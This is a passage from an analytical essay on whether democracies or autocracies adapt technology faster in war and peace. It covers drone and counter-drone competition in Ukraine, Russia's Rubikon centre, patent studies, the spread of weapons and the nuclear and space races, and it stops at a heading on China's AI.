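Most of these drones depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. *Adaptation War* (2025), by the retired Australian general Mick Ryan for the American think tank SCSP, compares drones and jamming to two species that keep forcing each other to evolve. Russia began the war with a lot of jamming equipment, but much of it was unreliable. Massicot's *How Russia Recovered* (2025) reports that a snap inspection found defects in 30% of the systems examined. According to a Russian military journal, malfunctions caused 60 to 70% of jamming failures between 2022 and 2024, and Ukrainian fire caused the rest.

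Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming because they are controlled through a thin cable that trails behind them, not by radio. Russia was the first to use them, and later the first to use them in large numbers, in the fighting over its Kursk region. Ukrainian forces had recovered an early one in March 2024, so they had months of warning. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. Jamming still matters because many other drones use radio or satellite navigation. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes soldiers running a large jamming antenna near the Belarusian border in October 2026 to help protect Kyiv.

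The longest exchange concerns the drones Russia sends against cities. Russia began launching Iranian-designed Shahed drones in September 2022 and later built its own in Tatarstan. Shooting them down with missiles was expensive, so Ukrainian firms and charities developed small, cheap drones to chase and destroy them. Ukraine had tested these interceptors in combat by 2025, but *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes 2026 as the year they began to work at scale. Interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% between February and March. Russia launched about 2,500 drones in a single week in May, after which its attacks declined noticeably.

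Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Harasym and colleagues say that Ukraine's political and military leaders failed to anticipate this. The leaders had some warning, because Ukrainians had found the wreckage of a jet-powered Shahed in January 2024. Openness made this evidence public, but that didn't lead the government to act on it.

Ukraine's defence against jet-powered drones recovered within months. It stopped only 50 to 60% of them in the summer but 77.4% by early December, roughly halving the share that got through, according to official figures in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). In November, a Ukrainian laser shot down a jet-powered drone for the first time, after cloud and fog had long kept the laser from working well (Heins, 2026, *Ukrainian combat laser intercepts Russian jet-powered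 drone for first time*).

Even so, Ukraine can improve its defence quickly and still suffer more damage if Russia increases production faster. If 45% of the 350 jet-powered drones Russia launched in June got through, that was about 160. At December's lower rate, about 340 would get through if Russia launched 1,500.

### Small makers and a central unit

Ukraine had only a handful of drone makers before the invasion and about 500 by 2025. Many began with donations or orders from a single brigade. In April 2023 the government set up Brave1, an agency that gives grants to defence start-ups and helps them test their products with soldiers. In 2025 it opened an online marketplace where units could compare and order drones, and the defence ministry also sent brigades money to buy drones directly.

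Some units can also earn equipment by uploading video of successful strikes. They receive points for each strike and spend them in the marketplace. In 2025 a destroyed tank was worth 40 points. Successful units therefore got more drones, and the government and manufacturers could see from those units' orders which designs soldiers thought worked.

This system produces many ideas but has trouble spreading them. A good drone may stay with the brigade that paid for it, and hundreds of small manufacturers make incompatible parts. The points may also favour units that are already well equipped, or targets that look good on video.

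Russia relies more on large factories and central orders than Ukraine does, but it has volunteers too. The Egmont Institute's *Beyond Lessons Learned* (2026) describes a "hybrid learning system" in which volunteer groups, private developers, veterans and military bloggers work alongside the defence ministry's own researchers. Early volunteer projects produced good ideas, but they depended on donations, and only part of the army learned from them.

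Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, created the Rubikon centre in August 2024 to fix this. Rubikon (also spelled Rubicon) combines research, buying, training and combat in one organisation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) explains that its teams receive drones directly from manufacturers and tell them what to change, which shortens the time between versions. The teams also teach ordinary units what they have learned. Within eight months, Rubikon was helping to drive Ukrainian forces out of Kursk by attacking their supply routes.

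Rubikon then grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later. Its standard combat detachment grew from 149 posts to 474. To fill these posts, Rubikon lowered its standards and took drone teams from regular units, which weakened those units. Ukraine did much the same when it expanded its own elite drone brigades. Even as a minister's favourite project, Rubikon still had little more than half of its planned 9,000 people in spring 2026.

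### What Russia could learn

Massicot, a specialist on Russia's armed forces, credits much of Russia's recovery to a deliberate effort to study the war. In 2022 the army sent researchers to front-line headquarters to interview soldiers and read commanders' logs. Their reports went to the general staff, military academies and arms makers. Arms makers responded slowly in the first year. The defence ministry then relaxed its rules, and the companies sent specialists into occupied Ukraine to repair equipment and study how it performed. Within about three years the army had made more than 450 interim changes to its combat manuals.

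Massicot divides military learning into five steps: gaining experience, analysing it, recommending changes, spreading the lessons and applying them. Russia is good at most of these but weak at applying the lessons. Some training centres still teach outdated methods. Russian research on battlefield medicine has improved greatly, yet HIV infections among front-line soldiers have surged, partly because field hospitals reuse syringes. Counting changes to manuals would therefore overstate how much Russia has adapted.

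Ryan had described a similar difference in *Russia's Adaptation Advantage* (2024). Ukraine was better at learning on the battlefield but struggled to spread lessons across its forces. Russian units were slower to learn because they were reluctant to report failure, but once Russia's leaders accepted a lesson, they could apply it throughout the army and industry. By 2025 Ryan was calling the Russians "fast followers" who could scale up changes faster than Ukraine. He based that view on interviews with senior Ukrainian officers, who knew their enemy well but may have noticed Russia's successes more than its failed experiments.

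Some Ukrainians agree. Maria Berlinska, who has trained Ukrainian drone pilots for years, wrote in August 2025 that Rubikon was "a system", while most of Ukraine's front was in chaos, RFE/RL reported. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, said in *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (2025) that Ukraine's small units did very well before Russia had an advanced drone operation, but that Kyiv now needed a clear central plan.

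Berlinska could complain on Facebook, but in July 2023 the Russian general Ivan Popov lost his command after complaining to his superiors about heavy casualties and a lack of radar for locating enemy artillery. In September 2024 two well-known Russian drone pilots died in an infantry assault after their commander, whom they had criticised, broke up their unit. Some bad news does reach Russia's leaders, since Russian bloggers protested loudly enough about the deaths that Belousov ordered an investigation.

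Minniti and Pili, in RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* (2026), argue that the Kremlin allows rapid change in tactics and technology but resists change in who makes decisions. They think it sees initiative at lower levels as a possible threat. This fits Talmadge's theory, because a drone team can become much better without endangering Putin, while a general with more freedom might threaten him. Massicot sees slightly more change in decision-making, because the army has begun teaching some junior officers to plan their own missions. Minniti and Pili warn against expecting too much change, since they know of no army that has transformed its organisation during a large conventional war.

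The problem could outlast the war. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, warns that tension between Russia's leaders and its officers may lead Russia to direct post-war reform towards preventing coups and rewarding loyalty.

### How much did the type of government matter?

Russia has more than three times Ukraine's population and roughly ten times its economic output, so it should be able to scale up more easily under any government. Ukraine is fighting for its survival, which gives its engineers and officials a reason to hurry that most democracies lack. An American procurement office in peacetime may not adapt as quickly as a Ukrainian brigade that expects an attack next week.

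Both countries also depend on foreign support. Western money and weapons helped Ukraine adapt in 2022, and its drone defences partly rely on Starlink, an American satellite network. Disruptions to Starlink threatened Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). Russia's long-range drones began as an Iranian design, and Chinese firms supply materials and parts for them.

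Ukraine's leaders don't currently face elections, so the threat of losing office can't explain much of how quickly Ukraine has adapted. Open criticism, private firms and freedom for local commanders are better explanations. These are more common in democracies, but an autocracy can allow some of them, as Russia has with its volunteers and bloggers.

The answer also depends on the date of the assessment. In February, Kofman wrote in *Ukraine's War of Endurance* (2026) that Ukraine's advantage in drones had diminished. By June, in *The Next Russia Threat* (2026), Kofman saw Russian forces struggling. Ukraine soon fell behind against jet-powered drones, but it had closed much of the gap by December.

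### Inventing and scaling

Whether inventing or scaling gives a larger advantage depends largely on how long a new weapon stays effective. Suppose Ukraine invents a drone and makes 1,000 a month, and Russia needs nine months to find a counter. Ukraine can use 9,000 before then. Meanwhile, Russia copies the drone after four months and makes 4,000 a month. If Ukraine also finds a counter in month nine, Russia will have used 20,000, more than twice Ukraine's total. If Ukraine finds one in month five, Russia will have used only 4,000.

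A country that invents quickly but produces slowly therefore does best when weapons become obsolete fast. Preparing a counter to its own invention before the enemy copies it can also help. Russia's method works better when a weapon stays useful long enough for a central organisation to test, choose and spread it. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Kateryna Bondar, 2026) describes Russia using the same method for AI-guided drones, trying available tools in combat and then expanding what works.

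Russia was first with fibre-optic drones, and Ukraine was first to use interceptors in large numbers, so the popular summary that Ukraine invents and Russia scales is only partly right. It is more accurate about spreading lessons across units than about production. Ukraine can mass-produce a good drone, but it has found it harder to get every brigade to use one well.

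## Do democracies invent and adopt technology faster?

Ukraine's early lead in drones fits the philosopher Karl Popper's argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that free societies are more inventive. He argued that people can find mistakes in a scientific theory but never prove it true, so knowledge grows fastest where anyone may criticise anyone else's ideas. A government that punishes critics keeps its mistakes, as the Soviet Union did in genetics. Researchers now call the claim that democracy leads to more innovation the Popper hypothesis.

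Democracies invent more than autocracies, but this is largely because they are richer. Countries show little sign of becoming more inventive when they become democracies. Threats from abroad seem to matter more than the type of government for how readily a country adopts other countries' inventions.

### Patents before and after democracy

*Effects of the institutional change based on democratization on origin and diffusion* (2020) compared countries' patents per person in the late 1990s with their Freedom House scores from a few years earlier. Differences in these scores accounted for about 27% of the variation in patents. A country with a 10% higher democracy score had about 26% more patents per person, but only 4% more when compared with countries that had the same income.

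Comparing each country before and after it becomes a democracy is a better test. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) did this for 156 countries between 1964 and 2010. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in countries that democratised with the change over the same years in countries that did not. If patents doubled in both groups, the estimated effect of democracy would be zero. The paper found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or how original they were.

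In *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion, that democracy increased innovation. They measured innovation by patent and trademark applications in 132 countries between 1980 and 2017. Their method, panel GMM, allows for countries' tendency to keep innovating from one year to the next. It also uses earlier values of the data as instruments, although those could influence today's innovation in other ways.

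The most recent of these tests, *Democracy's limited impact on innovation* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2024), covers 61 developing countries from 2013 to 2020. Instead of patents, it uses a broader score from the Global Innovation Index, which also covers things like creative goods and online creativity. It found no significant link between this score and democracy, using either Freedom House or Polity ratings. But few countries change their political system much in eight years, so a real effect would have been hard to detect.

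### A free press

In *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024) suspected that earlier results conflicted because democracy affects innovation only indirectly. They tested two possible routes using data from 121 countries from 2000 to 2010. Democracies might protect property and contracts better, which makes inventing more profitable. They might also let information circulate more freely, which helps inventors find and combine ideas. Strong property protection and free information don't always go together. Singapore, for example, is very friendly to business but censors its media.

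Only the second route, a freer press, seemed to matter. Each extra point on the 21-point Polity scale was associated with 0.93 more points of press freedom, as rated by Reporters Without Borders. Each extra point of press freedom was associated with about 0.5% more American patents for the country's inventors. A country that moved from −6 (autocracy) to +6 (democracy) would gain about 5.9% more of these patents through a freer press.

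That 5.9% is only the part of democracy's effect that comes through a freer press. Holding press freedom and market rules constant, Yoon and colleagues estimate that the same move from −6 to +6 would cut patents by about a third. The benefit of a freer press would offset only a small part of that loss, leaving an overall fall of about 29%, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.087).

Causation could also run the other way, if people in inventive countries demand a freer press and more democracy. To rule this out, the team tried the instrument that Blum used for military budgets, the level of democracy in the rest of the region. It predicted democracy too weakly, so they subtracted each country's own democracy level from the regional average. The new instrument predicts democracy better, but it is partly made up of the country's own democracy level, which it was meant to replace. I expect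 a free press to help inventors, but this study is only modest evidence that it does.

### What patents leave out

The researchers disagree partly because they counted different things. Gao and colleagues used an American patent database, which can miss useful inventions by small firms in new democracies that never pay for an American patent. Wang and colleagues included trademarks, which protect brands and can multiply when a country opens its markets, even if nobody invents anything.

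Patents also vary enormously in value. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025), which builds a database of old German patents, notes that only a minority protect valuable innovations. Chinese local governments spent years paying firms to file patents, which encouraged worthless ones. The Soviet Union mostly gave its inventors certificates and kept the rights for the state. When communism fell, former Soviet inventors had new reasons to seek patents, so patent counts could rise without any increase in invention. Secret weapons may never appear in patent counts.

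Yoon and colleagues also allowed only two years for a change in democracy to affect patents. A student who starts a science degree when a dictatorship falls may not invent anything for ten years, and new universities take even longer to produce inventors. If democracy helps mainly by educating people and teaching them to question authority, studies that allow so little time will miss most of the benefit.

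Following countries over time also has a drawback, because many never switch between democracy and autocracy. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) finds that only 73 of 148 countries changed category in one widely used dataset on democracy and growth. Such a test can't learn anything from differences in research between Sweden and Saudi Arabia, because neither country changed. The result depends on countries in transition, and transitions often come with recessions or unrest that disrupt research.

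Researchers may also be looking at the wrong feature of government. *Political Decentralization and Technological Innovation* (Taylor 2007) tests the common belief that countries innovate more when they divide power among many bodies, because inventors turned away by one body can try another. In the 1980s, for example, interest groups persuaded the executive branch to slow American AIDS research, but Congress, states and cities supported it.

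Taylor examined patents, scientific publications and high-technology exports and found no advantage for decentralised countries. France, Sweden, Israel and Finland all have fairly centralised governments and innovate at or near the technological frontier. He suspected that pressure from other countries mattered more than decentralisation.

### Why a ruler might block a machine

Most countries adapt to new technology mainly by adopting what others have invented. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad cite estimates that foreign technology accounts for 90% or more of technology-based productivity growth in most countries. Governments can hinder adoption with bans, monopolies or safety rules.

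*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) explains why a ruler might block a technology that would make the country richer. New technology can create new fortunes, move people into cities and weaken the groups that keep the ruler in power. A ruler who expects to lose office as a result may prefer a poorer country that he still controls. Emperor Francis I of Austria, for example, resisted railways because he feared they would bring revolution.

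Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to a ruler, and a new technology would bring in 10 in extra taxes. He gains by allowing it only if it raises his chance of losing power by less than 10 percentage points. A secure king might face an extra risk of 2 points and so allow it, while an insecure dictator might face an extra 20 points and so block it.

The disruption might also add 20 points to an elected leader's risk, but if blocking the technology would anger voters and add 25 points, allowing it is safer. Rulers are therefore least likely to block technology when they are very secure or face strong political competition, and most likely to block it in between. This resembles the earlier theory that a secure king can hire clever ministers more safely than a junta can.

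A foreign threat also makes the dictator more willing to allow the technology. If refusing it would add 15 points to his risk of defeat by a better-armed neighbour, the extra risk of accepting it falls from 20 points to 5, so he would allow it.

Democracies block technology too, usually because existing firms or workers lobby against it. Taxi companies, for example, have fought ride-hailing apps in many cities in democracies. An elected government may give in to such groups even when it has little to fear from the technology itself. Milner and Solstad report that Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated the effect of lobbies to be equivalent to half of the observed variation in how technologies spread.

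Trade can determine who loses from new technology. One example is a country ruled by landowners who need cheap farm labour. If the country doesn't trade, better factory machinery makes manufactured goods cheaper and leaves more people looking for farm work, so the landowners gain. If it trades freely, world markets set the price of manufactured goods. Better machinery then lets factories expand and draw workers away from the farms, which raises wages and hurts the landowners.

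In this model, opening to trade gives an autocracy's rulers a reason to resist new technology, but gives voters in a democracy a reason to want it. Data for 1980–2000 support this prediction, as countries that both democratised and opened to trade adopted technology faster than the separate effects of the two changes would suggest. Democratising behind high trade barriers may speed up adoption much less, because low-skilled workers can lose from new machines and vote against them.

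### Two centuries of adoption

Milner and Solstad used data on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years to test how foreign threats affect adoption. They found that countries adopted technology faster when power was spread among several strong states than when one or two dominated. Leaders in a more competitive world have more to fear from falling behind. In 1931, for instance, Stalin said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten.

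This helps explain why technology spreads in waves, but not which governments adopt it faster. Milner and Solstad say they are not trying to explain why some countries adopt sooner than others.

Weapons allow a more direct comparison. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records when each country first used each of 29 kinds of weapon, from flintlock muskets to armed drones, and how many years that was after the first adopter. The table shows how many years sooner countries with certain characteristics adopted a weapon.

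| Characteristic | On its own | Holding the other four constant | Also comparing each country with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| At war within ten years of the weapon's introduction | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| A neighbour adopted it within ten years | 7.0 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Above-median military and industrial resources | 7.3 | 4.7 | 1.1* |
| Above-median income per person | 6.3 | 4.5 | −0.3* |
| Democracy | 4.5 | 1.3* | −0.2* |

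(An asterisk marks an estimate that could easily be due to chance.)

Democracies adopted new weapons about four and a half years sooner than autocracies on average, but most of that lead disappears after accounting for wealth, resources and neighbours. In the last column, the plausible range runs from democracies adopting about three years later to almost three years sooner, so the data don't show that either kind of government is quicker. It is a little surprising that there is no clear sign that democracies are slower, because they tend to spend less on their armed forces in peacetime.

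War and well-armed neighbours remain important throughout. The result for war needs some care, however, because a country counts as having been at war if it fought at any time in the weapon's first ten years, even if it adopted the weapon before the war. The comparison also leaves out countries that never adopted a given weapon, so it doesn't show whether autocracies or democracies are more likely to never adopt one.

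First use also differs from wide use. Armies usually replace old weapons quickly once they choose new ones, because one organisation makes the decision and wants standard equipment. Tsarist Russia adopted a new rifle in 1891 and had made two million within five years. For a civilian technology to spread, thousands of firms or millions of households have to adopt it, and a government order may help much less.

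Autocrats have a further reason to buy advanced weapons. Hariri and Wingender found that the start of a resistance movement raised the chance of democratisation a year later by about 15 percentage points in poorly armed autocracies, but made little difference in well-armed ones. Autocrats might therefore adopt new weapons, such as machine guns, even if they would block other technologies, such as railways.

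### Steel, railways and coercion

Autocracies have a clearer advantage in building heavy industry. *Regimes and Industrialization* (Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen, 2020), a V-Dem working paper, uses up to 200 years of data from most of the world to compare two imaginary countries that both start as harsh autocracies. One becomes about as democratic as 1950s Britain and stays that way for ten years, while the other does not change. Five years after that, the autocracy would carry about 49% more freight by rail, and manufacturing would make up about three percentage points more of its economy.

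The team offers three reasons. Subsidies and tariffs reward the small groups that autocrats often depend on. Autocrats also have more to fear from losing a war than democratic leaders do, and industry supplies the army. Finally, autocrats can seize land and suppress unions, so they can build a railway or a dam without years of court cases.

Most of the results hold when communist countries are excluded, so those countries alone do not explain them. Energy use also rises more under autocracy. Iron and steel production is an estimated 24% higher, but this difference is not statistically significant in the main test.

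Industrial output can be a poor guide to technological progress. During the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese government took people's pots and pans to make steel in backyard furnaces, and much of the metal was useless. Rail freight can also be a misleading measure, because a country that switches from trains to lorries will look less industrial. An autocracy may be good at building more of a known technology and still be slow to replace it with a better one.

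### Police orders and facial recognition

Facial recognition is a newer technology that helps rulers stay in power. *AI-tocracy*, the study of AI and protest in China mentioned earlier, also examined whether police purchases made AI firms more innovative. Its data included 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly 3 million government contracts, ScienceBlog reported. Beraja and colleagues tracked the firms that won contracts from police agencies in places that had just had more unrest than usual.

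Within two years of winning its first such contract, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for the government, but many were for ordinary customers. Firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. One explanation is that the police gave firms large amounts of data as well as money, and software trained on surveillance images can have commercial uses.

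Firms that won police contracts had not been producing software any faster than other firms beforehand, which is evidence against the idea that they were simply stronger firms that would have grown anyway. Contracts from other parts of the same local governments had a smaller effect than police contracts. The team found similar results when they used the weather to predict unrest, since people protest less in bad weather and there is no obvious reason rain would improve an AI firm's software.

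The finding is good evidence that repression and innovation can support each other, at least in one industry, but weaker evidence about China's ability to make major discoveries. Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as mostly small inventions, and they don't claim that repression is the main reason for the rise of Chinese AI. They also note that American military research helped create the internet, so democracies can stimulate civilian technology with government orders too.

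Other work suggests that China's advantage is specific to certain technologies. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) accepts the usual view that authoritarian rule harms innovation on average, but argues that AI may be an exception because governments can collect so much data. Photographs of faces are useful for training facial recognition systems, but much less useful for training AI to write software or prove theorems.

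*The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) found that patents for AI and for AI-enhanced robots are more closely linked in China than in Europe or the United States. It attributes this partly to the Chinese state directing money to chosen technologies and encouraging firms to combine their work. Such coordination could help integrate AI with factories and machines. However, the study measures how closely the two kinds of patenting move together, not the quality of each country's robots.

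### Growth since 2000

Narita (2025), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, finds that democracy slowed economic growth, whereas we might expect it to speed growth if democracies were quicker to use new technology. He updates his earlier work with Sudo and estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in democracy, roughly the difference between Mexico and Denmark, cut annual growth by 2.2 percentage points between 2001 and 2019. He estimates that it also cut the growth of research spending by 2.1 points and of productivity by 0.4 points.

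Narita found a similar result when he replaced official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night. He attributes the slower growth to rising populism and protectionism in democracies. If he is right, it results from recent choices by voters and politicians, and different choices could reverse it.

The size of the estimate is a reason to doubt it. Narita puts the gap in democracy between the United States and China at three standard deviations. Taken literally, his result implies that with China's political system, the United States would have grown 6.6 percentage points faster each year, averaging nearly 9% over the period instead of about 2%. Rich countries almost never grow that fast, because they already use the technology that poorer countries can copy to catch up.

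Narita tries to isolate democracy's effect with five sets of instruments, including the death rates of early European settlers, population density in the 1500s and the languages people speak. He calls them "not ideal" because such differences could affect growth in many ways other than through democracy. He argues that their biases probably point in different directions, and controlling for each country's initial income changed the results little. Even so, he draws no causal conclusion about what happens when a country becomes more democratic.

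Estimates of democracy's effect on economic growth are too unsettled to show which kind of government makes better use of technology. Using data mostly from the twentieth century, Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% in the long run. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* re-examined their work and found a smaller long-run effect when it allowed countries to follow different trends and adjust at different speeds. Even if economists agreed on the effect, growth would be an indirect measure of technology use because it also depends on trade, debt and population.

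### Speed after a shock

Most of these studies measure how much a country invents or produces, not how quickly it responds to something unexpected. Suppose a rival of two countries reveals a new weapon. Over the next year, one country files 10,000 patents, as it does every year, while the other files 3,000, up from its usual 1,000. The first country would rank higher in a comparison of patents, although only the second increased its patenting in response to the weapon.

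The police purchases in China come closer to measuring response time. Local agencies bought more facial recognition in the first three months after unrest, which is quick for any government. But they already understood the danger of unrest, and firms had the technology ready to sell. After a capability surprise, officials may not know what the danger is or whether anything on the market can help.

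The arms data do measure delay, but the delay starts when the first country adopts a weapon, which may be long before any other country sees a reason to worry. Prussia began using a breech-loading rifle in the 1840s. Soldiers could reload it lying down and fire three to five times as fast as with older rifles. Only a few of Prussia's allies copied it before the Prussian army beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870, nearly every state had adopted breech-loaders.

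Most governments took more than twenty years to respond, counting from the 1840s, but about four counting from the Austrian defeat. Hardly any of them were democracies at the time, so autocracies can adopt a weapon quickly once a war has shown what it can do. A fairer test of the two systems would count from each weapon's first major success in battle. Researchers could try this because the arms data are public.

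## Which governments have moved fastest in technology races?

The atomic bomb allows this kind of comparison, because every government learned on the same day, 6 August 1945, that it worked. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later, Britain took seven years and China took nineteen. Counting from Hiroshima makes Britain and China look slower than they were, because neither decided to build a bomb straight away. (China's communist government did not exist until 1949.)

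| Country | Decision to build a bomb | First test | Time from decision | Time from Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 1941 | July 1945 | 3 years 9 months | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | 4 years |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months | 7 years 2 months |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years 9 months | 19 years 2 months |

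The starting dates are debatable. Stalin had approved a small project by early 1943, six and a half years before the first Soviet nuclear test. A book review for the Carnegie Endowment (2013) puts China's time at about half a decade, which would fit a count from 1959, when Moscow broke a promise to supply a sample bomb.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American atomic bomb, passed its design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Britain had scientists who had worked beside Fuchs, but the United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets in 1946 and Britain was nearly bankrupt. The Soviet Union became the second country to build the bomb, ahead of Britain, but espionage and money may explain why the autocracy beat the democracy.

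Germany had a head start on the atomic bomb but never came close to building one. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the German army took over uranium research the next year. Early in 1942 the army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the project. That June, Albert Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money he needed, and Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer stopped expecting a weapon.

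The army's forecast was reasonable, since Germany surrendered two months before even the Americans had a bomb to test. But the regime had caused some of the weakness by driving out many Jewish physicists, several of whom later worked on the American bomb. A faulty measurement also led the remaining scientists to choose heavy water over graphite for their reactors. The heavy water came from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked, and no German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction.

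### Scientists and their rulers

Later bomb projects should have been easier, because much of the science was public by then. In fact they went much worse, as Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, pointed out. He counted seventeen projects with a clear commitment from the country's leaders. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and those took about seventeen years. (Germany is not on the list, because its leaders never made the commitment.)

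Hymans thinks the main reason is how rulers treated their scientists. In the early projects, scientists and engineers largely controlled their own work, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Most later projects were in developing countries where a "big man" could overrule experts at will. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. The countries that failed were richer at the start than those that succeeded, with an average income per person of $5,520 against $3,773, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the failures.

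Mao Zedong constantly overruled experts, but Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge of China's nuclear bomb project, chose people for their skill and kept politics away from them. China tested its bomb three years ahead of schedule and two years before Mao's Cultural Revolution, which sent leading nuclear scientists to work on pig farms. The project to build a nuclear submarine was still unfinished when the Cultural Revolution began, and it suffered badly. Mao ruled during both projects, so the type of government can't explain why the bomb project did so much better.

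*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews of Hymans's book on nuclear weapons projects, contains two good objections. Matthew Fuhrmann noted that the Soviet Union, by Hymans's theory, should have mismanaged its scientists, yet it ran the second-fastest project. The United States ran the fastest, although it scored lower than Britain or France on Hymans's measure of government capacity. Fuhrmann suspected that urgency mattered more than Hymans allowed, since the Americans were fighting a world war.

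Gaurav Kampani objected that Saddam Hussein mostly left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Much of the bad management came from the chief scientist, who insisted on an unproven technique. Iraq also lacked engineers and industry. The same regime did build missiles and chemical weapons.

Kampani's point about Iraq weakens the claim that meddling rulers caused the failures, but it fits the broader claim that a bomb project needs competent managers and free discussion among its scientists. Democracies are more likely to provide both. But hardly any of the ten later projects began in a democracy, so Hymans's averages can't show whether a democracy would have done better after 1970.

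### After Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both superpowers had announced satellite plans in 1955, so the launch should not have surprised anyone in Washington, but the public reaction did. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to America.

| Days after Sputnik | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 | The Soviet Union launches a second satellite, carrying a dog |
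| 63 | An American rocket explodes on the launch pad on live television |
| 119 | The United States puts its first satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit |
| 126 | The Defense Department creates the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) |
| 298 | President Eisenhower signs the act creating NASA |
| 333 | Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act |

The United States responded to Sputnik quickly for a government with so many veto players, and nearly all of its response built on earlier work. In September 1956, Wernher von Braun's army team had tested a rocket that could probably have reached orbit with one more working stage, but the administration had given the satellite job to the navy. When the army team received the order in November 1957, it launched a satellite within 84 days. NASA took over an aeronautics agency that dated from 1915 and had about 8,000 staff and its own laboratories.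 Supporters of federal aid for students had also been drafting proposals for years, while disputes over racial segregation and church schools repeatedly defeated education bills.

After Sputnik, almost everyone thought the United States had to respond. Eisenhower, a Republican, thought the alarm excessive, but Democrats controlled Congress, and their Senate leader, Lyndon Johnson, began hearings within two months. Neither party wanted voters to blame it for falling behind. In Tsebelis's terms, the existing policy was now so bad for every veto player that they could all accept a large change.

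The same alarm led American intelligence agencies to seriously overestimate the Soviet missile force. They forecast that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true figure was probably below ten, and the United States was well ahead. Eisenhower had doubted the gap all along, partly because of photographs from spy planes, but he couldn't publish them without revealing how he got them. The correction took almost four years, and the country still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles afterward.

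A smaller mistake took about as long to fix. The education act made students who wanted loans swear that they did not support overthrowing the government. Several universities refused to take part, and Congress repealed the requirement in 1962.

The United States won the race to the Moon, though the Soviet Union had put the first human in space in April 1961. Kennedy proposed a Moon landing the following month, and American astronauts landed there eight years later, in July 1969. Soviet leaders did not commit to a landing until August 1964. Even then, they divided the work among rival design bureaus, whose chiefs quarrelled over engines and fuel. Their Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights.

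### The network the Soviet Union never built

Rivalry inside the government also stopped the Soviet Union from building a national computer network, as Benjamin Peters describes in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army computing expert, wrote to Khrushchev proposing that economic planners share the military's computers. His proposal criticised the defence ministry, whose officials judged it. Kitov lost his post and party membership.

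Viktor Glushkov, who ran a computing institute in Kyiv, began promoting a civilian computer network in 1962. He wanted a centre in Moscow connected by telephone lines to about 200 regional centres and 20,000 computers in factories and offices. The network would carry the information planners needed to run the economy.

The plan for a national computer network reached the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, on 1 October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, largely because it would give power to the rival statistics office. The Politburo approved more computers but not the network to connect them. Ministries then built their own systems, many of which could not exchange data. Factory managers had little reason to object, since a working network would have made it harder for them to lie about their output.

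Eisenhower's administration set up ARPA after Sputnik. In October 1969, about three and a half years after its director approved the money, the agency connected the first two computers on ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet. Peters observes that the Americans succeeded through state funding and cooperation among researchers, while Soviet institutions competed with one another like rival firms.

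Comparing ARPANET with Glushkov's network somewhat favours the Americans, because ARPANET began as a way for a few laboratories to share computers, while Glushkov's network was meant to help run an economy. But Soviet engineers had already built large networks for air defence, where one ministry was in charge. Glushkov needed several ministries to agree, and because the Politburo under Leonid Brezhnev preferred consensus to giving orders, each ministry could in effect veto the project.

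### How far behind is China in AI?

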